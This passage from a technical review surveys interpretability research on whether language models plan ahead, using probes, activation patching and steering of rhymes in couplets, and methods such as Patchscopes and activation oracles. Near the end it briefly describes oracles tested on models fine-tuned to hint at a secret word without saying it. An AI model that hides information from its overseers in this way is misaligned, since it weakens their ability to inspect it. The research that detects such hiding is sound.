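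With handwritten prompts, the transplant usually did worse than the linear probes. Pal and colleagues therefore trained a *soft prompt*, ten artificial input vectors adjusted to draw out the activation's information about the token after next. At the best layers, the transplant with this prompt predicted that token with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a *bigram* model, which predicts each token from the one before it.

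Accuracy fell slowly with distance. For names that span several tokens, it was 44% two tokens ahead, 42% three ahead and 37% four ahead, and it was similar or slightly higher for text in general. But the transplant test supplies the correct words in between, so when the model predicts "City", it has the words "New York" as well as the transplanted activation. The bigram baseline accounts for this when there is one word in between, but with two or three, a fair baseline would need to use all of them. The linear probes don't receive these words, which may partly explain why they scored only about half as high.

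Accuracy was also much higher when the model was confident in its next token. The soft prompt predicted the token after next 95% of the time when the model gave its next token a probability above 90%, but only 26% when that probability was below 30%. The method therefore works best where the next token is easy to predict, as in the middle of a stock phrase.

The transplant intervention shows that one activation is enough to get the model to produce later words when researchers supply a prompt trained for that purpose. It doesn't show that the model relies on this activation in ordinary text, because when GPT-J writes "York" in the original passage, its attention heads can still read "Madison Square Garden" directly.

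Researchers still use linear probes to predict upcoming text. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies one at the position where a model predicts "a" or "an". In late layers, the probe's top five predictions include the word after the article up to about 90% of the time, far more often than for randomly chosen tokens.

### Prepared for later, or useful now?

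An activation could contain "York" for two reasons. The first is what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb. Recalling that the arena is in New York City helps the model predict "New", and the same information happens to help with "York" one step later. The second is pre-caching, where the model would store "York" even if it didn't help with "New". The gap between ordinary and myopic training measures how much a task depends on pre-caching.

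In one version of their task with sums of sines, only 1% of positions required the sum, so the sine of any given number had a 90% chance of never being needed. Ordinary training still gave a much lower loss than myopic training, 0.096 against 1.10 after scaling for how rarely the sum was needed. Linear probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer, so the model had computed it in advance even though it would probably never use it.

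Multiplication gave a similar result. An ordinary transformer multiplied four-digit numbers by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, compared with 26% for a myopic one. Wu and colleagues also padded five-digit numbers with zeros to a length of ten digits. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so a model can use those positions to work on the product. With padding, the ordinary model improved to 99% accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. Longer inputs also make it harder for attention to find the right digits, which may explain part of that drop.

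For ordinary language, the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so about 94% of the benefit of context remained when training did not reward preparing for later tokens. Another model, trained only to predict the next token, could read the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones.

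The experiments on Pythia models, where the gap grew with model size, used 64-token passages, which leave little room for long-range preparation. The models had also been through ordinary training before the myopic fine-tuning began, so the size of the gap depends partly on how quickly fine-tuning could change what they had learned. The trend suggests that today's much larger models pre-cache more, but these results don't show how much more.

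Breadcrumbs and pre-caching don't explain every case. Rofin and colleagues measured how different parts of the training signal contributed to the board representation in an Othello model. For squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, the signal from predicting the next move had no clear effect. Pre-caching contributed, but circuit sharing seemed to contribute more.

### Can the prompt predict the whole response?

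Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead. They trained probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict six attributes of its response:

| Attribute | What the probe had to predict |
|---|---|
| Response length | The number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | The number of steps in a solution to a maths problem |
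| Character choice | Which animal the model would introduce into a story |
| Multiple-choice answer | Which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning |
| Answer confidence | Whether its answer to a hard question would be correct |
| Factual consistency | Whether its verdict on a statement would match the truth |

The probes had one hidden layer, but most needed few hidden units. Performance levelled off at about 16 units for length and reasoning steps, 32 for the animal and the multiple-choice answer, and 8 for the two attributes about correctness. Dong and colleagues tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and their base models. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models, but more weakly in the base models. For the other four attributes, the probes beat random guessing in both kinds of model.

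The probes also transferred between datasets. A probe for reasoning steps trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, still gave useful predictions on the harder problems in MATH. Scores fell but stayed above the baselines. Larger models gave better results within each model family, although size didn't predict the scores across families. The models were much worse than the probes at estimating the length of their own answers. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length.

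Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt. This follows almost directly from their definition, which counts any non-trivial prediction by a probe as response planning. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the representations they probed influence what the model writes.

In this setup, the probes would probably have some success even if the models did not plan. The models always wrote the most probable next token, so the prompt determined the entire response and all its attributes. The probes show only that some of these attributes are easy to compute from the activations. For example, a request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, and a probe can learn this from how the model represents the request.

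The two attributes that concern correctness are especially poor evidence of planning. The probe more likely detects that a medical question is difficult or that the model is unsure, since a model presumably doesn't plan to answer wrong. Transfer between datasets rules out quirks of a single dataset, but not these cues, because difficult questions from different datasets may produce similar activations. The animal and the multiple-choice answer are better candidates for a plan, since each is something specific that the model will write later.

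Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is an extreme case. When the current number is 6, the number $k$ steps later will be $6+2k$, so a linear probe that can read the current number could also perfectly predict the number a hundred steps later.

### Does the model use the predicted animal?

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the stories (usually at least 600 of 1,000) in which a model chose one of its four most common animals. They then trained a probe with 64 hidden units on the activation at the prompt's last token.

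On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe's average F1 score across the animals was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first, matching the original result. Scores were close to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

To test whether the models used this information, Hanna and Ameisen paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They ran the first prompt but replaced the activations at its last token, in every layer, with those from the second. The continuation therefore began with the word that the second prompt would have produced, and all later positions that attended to the patched token received the second prompt's activations. If those activations stored the choice of animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal.

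It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. The probe had therefore detected information at the last token that mostly didn't determine which animal appeared.

Hanna and Ameisen caution that the patch worked better on Llama-3-8B, the only model they tested from the original study, than on the other models. They also caution that several features might jointly determine the animal, in which case an intervention would have to change all of them. Since the patch replaced everything at the last token, any features it missed would have to be at earlier positions, such as the words of the story's first sentence. The result is therefore strong evidence against a plan stored mainly at the last token, but weaker evidence against one spread across the prompt.

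They still think planning is unlikely here, because the words before the animal rarely point to a particular one. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals can be small and curious, so the model could have written those words before choosing a fox. A simpler explanation of the probe's success is that the setting makes some animals more likely than others. The probe can guess the animal from the setting, and the model can use the setting again when it reaches the noun.

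Hanna and Ameisen patched only one of the six attributes, the animal, and a similar patch might have a larger effect on another, such as response length. But the animal was one of the most plan-like of the six, and its high probe score was a poor guide to whether the model used the information.

### How far ahead does the information reach?

Ma and Rui ran a control on general text before turning to couplets. They had three large models continue 1,200 passages from a broad collection of documents and trained linear probes to predict the token $k$ places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ grew. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies, at any layer of any of the three models.

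In couplets, the rhyme word comes on average about eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than the general-text probes predicted a token at the same distance. So a probe's success on couplets can't come from a general ability to predict tokens that far ahead. However, the rhyme word is also easier to predict, because the rhyme scheme rules out most of the vocabulary, while almost any word could appear at that distance in ordinary text.

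The negative result on general text also depends on the quality of the probes. For Llama-3.1-70B, a probe has a weight for each pairing of 8,192 activation values with 128,256 tokens, or over a billion weights. The number of test positions implies that the probes had only about 100,000 training examples. More data might reveal a weak signal eight tokens ahead. The activations could also contain the topic of the coming sentence without specifying its eighth word. The *Future Lens* experiments don't contradict this result, since they stopped at four tokens and used only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

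Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure the planning horizon without supervised probes. They trained an autoencoder to summarise all the activations over a prompt, except those in the last layer, as one of 256 codes. Another autoencoder summarised the last-layer activation at each later position as one of 64 codes. They counted how often the codes occurred together to estimate the mutual information between the prompt's activations and the model's state at each later position.

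They applied this to small transformers trained on different tasks. In an artificial language with strict grammatical rules, the shared information fell quickly, to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens after the first generated token. It stayed high in a path-finding task, where the prompt lists a graph's connections in random order and the model must write a route from a start node to a goal. On routes with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's activations shared more information with the second node than with the first, although the model had to write the first one sooner.

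Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. The structure of the graphs could explain part of this more simply. The goal always has exactly two neighbours, while the start has at least four, so the list of connections narrows down the last intermediate node more than the first. The model's accuracy is better evidence that it looks ahead. Four routes leave the start, and only two reach the goal. A model that picked one at random would begin correctly half the time, but the ordinarily trained model wrote a complete correct path 92% of the time. This argument fails on longer routes, where two of the three main routes were correct and the model's accuracy was only 60%, no better than picking one of the three at random.

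The activations also contained information about routes the model didn't take. They shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with a decoy on the short task, and 1.45 times as much on the long task. A model can therefore hold information about text it never writes, which is another reason not to treat everything decodable as its plan.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained conventional probes on the grammar task, but the results were inconclusive. Two-layer networks clearly beat guessing only for the next token. Beyond that, accuracy hardly changed with distance, and probes trained to predict later activations showed no clear pattern. By contrast, the mutual information on the same task had declined over several tokens.

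They argue that probe scores can mislead because they depend on how hard the target is to predict. Suppose $X$ is one of ten equally likely non-zero numbers. Let $Y_1$ always be 0, and let $Y_2$ equal $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads $X$ predicts $Y_1$ perfectly and often gets $Y_2$ wrong. Yet

$$I(X;Y_1) = 0, \qquad I(X;Y_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 10 \approx 1.66 \text{ bits}$$

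so $X$ contains information only about the target that the probe predicts less well. The example is a good argument against comparing raw scores. It has less force against studies that use a baseline, because always guessing 0 would also predict $Y_1$ perfectly, and the probe's gain would be zero.

In the grammar task, the autoencoder reduced an average of 135,168 numbers to a single code worth at most eight bits, so the mutual information estimate depends on what that code preserves. Even if two computations share information, the later one may not use the earlier one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore treat their figures as comparisons within a task, not as direct measurements of planning.

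Written reasoning shows more clearly when an answer becomes available. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small nonlinear probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each position in its chain of thought, across twelve tasks. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Probe accuracy stayed close to 50%, the rate for guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. Another task was to decide whether two points in a graph were connected, and there the probe could predict the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

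A failed probe is usually weak evidence that information is absent, but here the models' behaviour supports that conclusion. Without a chain of thought, they did little better than chance on these tasks, so they probably hadn't computed the answer in advance. On easier tasks, early activations did give a rough indication of the final answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching rather than a precise plan for the reasoning. Pattern matching may also explain the results of the multiple-choice probes that Dong and colleagues trained, since a model can often guess the answer to a common-sense question before it has worked out its explanation.

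## Do models choose a later word and write towards it?

The story task gave a model little reason to plan ahead, because a sentence about a small, curious animal can end with almost any animal. A rhyming couplet gives it more reason, because the first line determines the sound of the word that ends the second, about eight tokens in. The model can either choose that word early and write towards it, or choose it only on reaching the end of the line.

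### "Rabbit" at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit. They expected the model to improvise, combining rhyme and meaning only at the last word. To trace where "rabbit" came from, they built an attribution graph from a transcoder with 30 million sparse features.

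In the graph, features at the end of "grab it" activated features for rhyming with that sound. The rhyming features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then fed into features at the end of the second line that raise the score of "rabbit".

With the "rabbit" features suppressed at the line break, the model tended to write that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison as well as the animal. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the word "like" in the original line. It showed that the same "rabbit" features contributed to "like" by activating features that usually precede phrases such as "like a". So in this couplet, the representation of the last word also helped to produce the words before it, as backward planning requires.

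The researchers intervened at one position at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a feature for "green" taken from another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so there was nothing to suppress at other positions, but injecting "green" at those positions had no effect either.

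They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about boxes of books, injecting "green" produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". A general push towards a topic is a weaker explanation for this line than it would be for a line about meadows, because books have little to do with the colour and the sentence is still structured so that an adjective fits at the end. One listed "rabbit" line ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal and not just the word.

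The evidence for backward planning comes mainly from one couplet, since the 70% figure counts only last words. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the features or the model may not have planned. Jacopin (2026) also points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues don't report how strongly they steered or how probable the new words were without steering.

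### How to rhyme without a plan

In one of Ma and Rui's examples, the first line ends in "fright" and the second is "and hoped that dawn would end the night". A model could write the second line as far as "the" without representing any particular ending. At that point, it could detect that the line is nearly over, and an attention head could copy the sound of "fright" to the current position. The model could then combine that sound with the meaning of the sentence to produce "night", which rhymes with "fright" and is what dawn ends.

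A model that worked this way would still pass several tests for planning. A probe at the end of the first line could predict the sound of the coming rhyme, because the sound of "fright" is already there. Replacing the activation at "fright" with one from "fear" would change the rhyme, because the head would copy a different sound. But the replacement should not change the words between "fright" and the rhyme, so those words are the best place to look for evidence of a plan.

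Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit of this kind in the larger Qwen3 models. Certain features become active near the end of the second line and make attention heads attend to the end of the first, where other features represent that line's final sound. Boosting the first set of features early in the second line made models produce a rhyming word more than two words too early. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the same features on couplets that the models had rhymed every time, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time, although the lines stayed fluent.

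Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, seems to improvise as well. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it the line about the carrot, and it replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count a feature as planning for a later word if it promotes that word and if subtracting it at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later word, and makes the later word disappear. They found no such feature for "habit". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last position, where the model combined them with features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The test requires a feature for the word itself, so a model that planned only for the sound would also fail it.

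### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used Claude to write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing". They steered models from one rhyme family to another by adding the difference between the two families' average activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever worked better.

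Except for two base models that rhymed poorly anyway, the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without steering. In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Applying this intervention at the last word is much like editing the poem so that the first line ends in a different sound. A model that looked back at that sound only when it had to rhyme would also change its rhyme. The result therefore meets Maar and colleagues' definition of forward planning, but it doesn't show that the model had chosen a word in advance.

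The researchers use a *regeneration test* to examine the words between the two rhyming words. Suppose the first line ends in "brick" and the model continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the last word, then have the model finish "And stood for years, enduring every". The model no longer has anything to rhyme with, so any preference for "-ick" words must come from the words that remain. As a baseline, the researchers measure how often the regenerated words belong to the other rhyme families.

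Every model scored above this baseline. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present even in models with one billion parameters.

A shared topic could raise the score without any planning. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, so the second line may be too, which makes "night" or "light" a likely ending even with no rhyme to match. The steered version of the test helps to rule this out because the first line stays the same, but it can't do so completely, since lines from two rhyme families may differ in their typical topics.

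The test also doesn't show when the model settled on the rhyme. A model that chooses "night" with only three words left in the line might write "in the" to lead up to it, and those words would then make "night" easier to regenerate. This would be backward planning, but over a much shorter distance than in the carrot couplet.

Other results from Maar and colleagues suggest that the rhyme often takes effect late in the second line. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect. In the four couplets examined, the steered and unsteered lines diverged two to five words before the end. At that point, replacing only these heads' outputs with their steered values recovered 59% to 93% of the change in the model's preference between the two continuations. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually make a large contribution only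 near the end of the second line.

Steering can also change words earlier in the line. In one couplet, Gemma3 27B began the second line with "Now", and steering from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most likely next word from "it" to "all". A change this early is compatible with a plan for the whole line, but it doesn't show that "all" makes an "-ight" rhyme easier to reach.

### Do the words in between lead to the rhyme?

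Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen3. At the end of a couplet's first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted rhyme features from another couplet. The two largest models they steered, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, and in these two models it changed them more than random sampling did.

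Hanna and Ameisen then checked whether the new words suited the new rhyme. With the steering still on, they gave each model either its original second line or its steered one, without the last word. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have completed it with that rhyme more often, but it did so about equally often with both lines. An intervention can therefore change the words before the rhyme in ways that don't make the rhyme more likely, so a change of wording alone is weak evidence of backward planning.

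With the steering off, the models still ended the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost every time for their original lines. The rate for the original lines is inflated because the experiment included only couplets where the models had rhymed successfully, so the gap may overstate how much the original words prepared for the rhyme.

These results seem to contradict the regeneration test, which also included Qwen3 models. Part of the difference is that Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight influence from the words in between could show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, and the model could attend to it for the rhyme, which may have hidden such an influence. Both results make sense if the words in between often make the rhyme somewhat more likely but the model doesn't need them to produce it.

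Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over short phrases. In a minority of couplets, a feature for the rhyme word was active a little before the word, for example a "night" feature before "in the night". When they boosted such features in simple children's stories, the model sometimes changed the preceding words to fit. In a sentence about a girl who saw a cat, "and started to follow it" became "in the night". Larger models made such changes more often, but even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the boosted word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

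### Planning one word ahead

The evidence for backward planning is clearer when the goal is only a word or two away. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". When "a" was correct, every model predicted it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always chose "a", even when "an" was correct. Accuracy on "an" rose with model size, passing 80% at 14 billion parameters.

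In the task with dogs, models with fewer than eight billion parameters mostly failed to write "is" when one dog was left, even though they could work out the number. They wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", improvising the verb without using the number they were about to write.

Zeroing or boosting the features for the planned word mainly affected "an" and made little difference to "a", perhaps because "a" is the usual choice and needs no support from those features. Boosting helped even the four- and eight-billion-parameter models, so they have part of the mechanism. When these models got "an" wrong, they had far fewer active features for the planned word than when they got it right.

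Hanna and Ameisen report the same mechanism for "an accountant" and "is 1 dog left". A model might produce "an accountant" without planning if the phrase works as a single unit spread over several tokens, like a name, but "is 1 dog left" is much less plausible as such a unit. For verbs, a model might instead work out that the answer is singular without representing the number. Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma3 27B with questions such as how many keys are left when 4 out of 7 are lost. For that question, steering at the question mark made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they instead added "is" to the prompt by hand, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have affected the number directly, and not only through the verb.

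This case was unusually successful, since steering changed the number in at most 9% of answers on average. The result of the control also depends on the model. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models the wrong verb, "is", the models tended to write "1" to agree with it, so changing the verb alone could change their answer.

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect with articles in all 23 models. They asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and steered the models from one noun towards the other before the answer began. The models then more often used the article that fits the new noun, although they produced the noun itself less often than when it was the answer to the question.

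A model that plans for a later word in one kind of grammar may not do so in another. For the Spanish articles "el" and "la", Hanna and Ameisen found few features for the upcoming noun, and changing them had little effect. They found stronger evidence with Chinese measure words, which vary with the noun that follows, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping the upcoming noun's features produced the matching measure word in up to 52% of cases, though the experiment used only ten sentences. These uneven results fit Hanna and Ameisen's view that a model must learn to prepare for a goal separately in each kind of context.

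Models also seem to plan when they write code. Nainani and colleagues applied their test to 60 Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve, and found planning in some predictions and improvisation in others. One problem asked for the largest number that a list of digits can form. The model began its answer with "digits" and then sorted the list. A feature for "sort" was active just before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with "max", never sorted the list, and failed the problem's tests.

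Another example from Nainani and colleagues is less convincing. The model calculates tetrahedral numbers with a formula that contains $(n+2)$, and they trace its plan to write "2" back to a feature on the word "find" in the task description. That word presumably comes before the description mentions tetrahedral numbers. If so, the feature's activation there can't depend on which formula the model will need, and the feature probably affects the answer for some other reason.

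### Where does the model keep the rhyme?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for the planned word were at the line break. Ma and Rui examined the same position in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They measured how much better a probe could predict the coming rhyme word from the line break than from the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was clear in the largest model of each family but not in models with eight billion parameters or fewer.

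To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui replaced activations with those from a poem whose first line ended in a different rhyme. They used five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 continuations for each. The table shows how often the second line took the other rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer of one position:

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
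|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break had a clear effect. Ma and Rui then replaced one layer at a time. At the rhyme word, the replacement worked well in the early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30. At the line break, the effect rose around the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because results for the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

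The five attention heads from the earlier path-patching experiment account for most of this shift. They are in layers 28 and 30, and at the line break three of them put about 95% or more of their attention on the rhyme word. The model apparently copies the rhyme to the line break in these layers, and later positions read it from there.

Maar and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all 23 models, while steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. When they blocked attention to either position in Gemma3 27B, the model could still rhyme well, but it could not when they blocked both. The line break therefore seems to be a second source for the rhyme rather than a necessary one.

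A model can copy a sound to the line break without choosing a word there. It can then wait until the final word to attend to the line break, just as it can attend to "fright". Ma and Rui's experiment can't distinguish copying a sound from choosing a word, because it scored only the final rhyme and its prompts already supplied the first few words of the second line.

Maar and colleagues have some evidence that the line break can encode more than a rhyme sound. They steered the models between "night" and "light", which changed the chance of ending on a particular word by at most 50% in Gemma3 27B and 20% in Gemma2 9B. The two words rhyme, so a difference in rhyme can't explain the effect, but a difference in topic might, because they calculated the steering vectors from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other.

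In smaller models, the line break seems to have no influence on the rhyme. Jacopin tested Gemma 2 2B on pairs of four-line poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem. Replacing the activations at every layer of the following line break changed the fourth line's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement. The test could have detected a real rate of 1.4%. The activations from the two poems differed, so the line break contained some information about the rhyme word, but this information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

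Jacopin also injected features for single words at the line break, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku. With one set of features for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about." The injection had simply made "around" more likely as the next word. In Haiku, "green" came at the end of a line whose earlier words led up to it, which is much better evidence of a plan. Some of Jacopin's lines also ended in "around" or a rhyme for it, and a simple count of line endings would have scored these as successful steering.

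Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), described an early and irrevocable commitment in small models and presented it as consistent with the Haiku result. The later paper weakens that claim. It reports that the intervention worked next to the rhyme word rather than at the line break, and that three rhyme features the earlier analysis had recorded as active had activations of exactly zero. Jacopin considers improvisation the simplest explanation for the small models, but treats it as an inference from the absence of other evidence. The replacement test did not change the activations at the earlier rhyme word, so it doesn't conflict with successful steering there. Jacopin also injected features at every position of prompts that stopped just before the final rhyme, and they worked only at the last position or the one before it. But the search selected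 features that directly promote output words, so they may not resemble the rhyme information that Maar and colleagues changed.

### Why do the conclusions differ?

The table sorts the results by the three grades of claim:

| Model and task | Decodable or visible as features | Causally used | Working as a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Planned words at the line break in about half of the poems | Yes, with 70% success in 25 poems | Yes in the carrot couplet, but unmeasured across poems |
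| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | Coming rhyme, at the rhyme word and the line break | Yes, at both positions | Words in between favour the rhyme, but the distance is unclear |
| Most other open models, couplets | Coming rhyme, at the rhyme word and in some larger models at the line break | Yes at the rhyme word, with little or no effect at the line break | Words in between favour the rhyme more than chance in the models tested |
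| Qwen3-14B, couplets | Features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line | Yes, with about 40% success | Little, and mostly in short phrases |
| Gemma-2-2B, carrot couplet | No separate test | Features for "habit" matter only at the last position | No sign |
| Qwen3-14B, "an" and "is" | Features for the coming noun or number | Yes | Yes, about one word ahead |
| Gemma-2-2B, code | Features for later tokens | Yes, in some problems | Yes, in some problems |

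Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues require only a representation of the rhyme's sound, which every model needs in order to rhyme, and some tendency of the words in between to favour that rhyme, so it isn't surprising that they found planning in every model. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the words in between make the model better at reaching the goal, and Nainani and colleagues require a feature for a specific later word, so a model can easily pass the first test and fail these two.

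Ma and Rui report that only Gemma-3-27B has a causally active planning site at the line break, and that the other models rely on the rhyme word throughout. This doesn't rule out planning in the other models. A model could also plan with a representation at the rhyme word, if its attention heads read from there early enough to shape the whole line.

Adding an average difference or replacing a whole activation changes everything that distinguishes two rhymes at that position, but Hanna and Ameisen changed only the sparse features that their automatic search identified as rhyme features. They estimate that this search misses a fair number of rhyme features. These omissions may partly explain why their steering produced the new rhyme only 40% of the time, and may also have weakened their test of backward planning.

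Size probably explains some of the remaining difference. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improve with scale and that forward planning develops first. But size isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-70B keeps information about the rhyme at the rhyme word, while the much smaller Gemma-3-27B moves it to a later token. Instruction tuning also raised most of Maar and colleagues' measures of planning, and Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B already planned in code, but less successfully than the instruction-tuned version.

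It is harder to say how far Claude 3.5 Haiku really differs from the open models, because the studies used different methods. Lindsey and colleagues traced individual words in a few poems and didn't run a regeneration test. The studies of open models measured hundreds of couplets but rarely followed a specific planned word through the line. Anthropic researchers have since studied couplets again in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a natural language autoencoder instead of a transcoder.

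## How does a natural language autoencoder turn an activation into text?

A linear probe can detect a planned rhyme only if a researcher has trained it to predict rhymes. This works for couplets, where the form tells researchers what to look for, but not when they don't know what plan or fact an activation might contain. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) note in *Patchscopes* that probing is hard to scale to many categories and that researchers may not know all the categories in advance. Sparse features avoid this problem, but someone then has to work out what each feature stands for. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in English without receiving a question about it.

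### Earlier ways to read an activation

The simplest earlier method is the *logit lens*, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes one activation $h$ from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it came from the last one. Apart from a normalisation step, it computes

$$\text{scores} = W_U h$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The output is a list of the highest-scoring tokens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that intermediate layers may organise information differently from the last layer, which makes the list less reliable. The *tuned lens* corrects for this with a learned transformation at each layer. Both lenses mainly indicate the next token, so they are of limited use for finding plans. The more recent *Jacobian lens* measures how small changes to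 an activation affect the final layer at the same position and at later ones, averaged over many prompts. It can therefore list words that the activation tends to promote further ahead, but only as single tokens.

*Patchscopes* has the model write the text itself. Researchers give the model a second prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replace the activation at the question mark with the one they want to read. This prompt encourages the model to name what the activation represents. A prompt such as "Tell me facts about X" is meant to elicit more detail. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the last token of "Alexander the Great" this way, the model produced "Great Britain" from early layers and "the Great Depression" from later ones, and it identified Alexander only from layers after those. The transplants in *Future Lens* are a special case of the method.

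Patchscopes needs no training, but an ordinary model has never learned to describe activations, and inserting one in an unfamiliar place can disrupt the model. The layers after the patch can also add information that wasn't in the activation. If a model receives an activation for "United Kingdom" and names London as the largest city, it may have recalled London only in those later layers.

*LatentQA*, by Pan and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions about activations. In one example, researchers instruct the target model to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply and save the activation at the end of the instruction. The training question is how the assistant crafts its responses. The researchers know the correct answer should describe a sense of self-assured victory because they chose the instruction.

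Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million training examples. Some asked about hidden instructions and others asked yes-or-no questions, for instance about the sentiment of a review. In a third kind, the oracle had to predict the tokens before or after the activations it received. An *activation oracle* takes a question together with one or more activations $v_i$, each of which it adds to the activation $h_i$ at a placeholder token:

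$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The formula gives every added vector the same length as the activation already there. The output is a free-form answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' activations.

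Researchers must already know the answers to most of the questions in this training. At test time, the question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked "Is the model planning to rhyme with 'rabbit'?" might answer yes because that is plausible, whatever the activation contains.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

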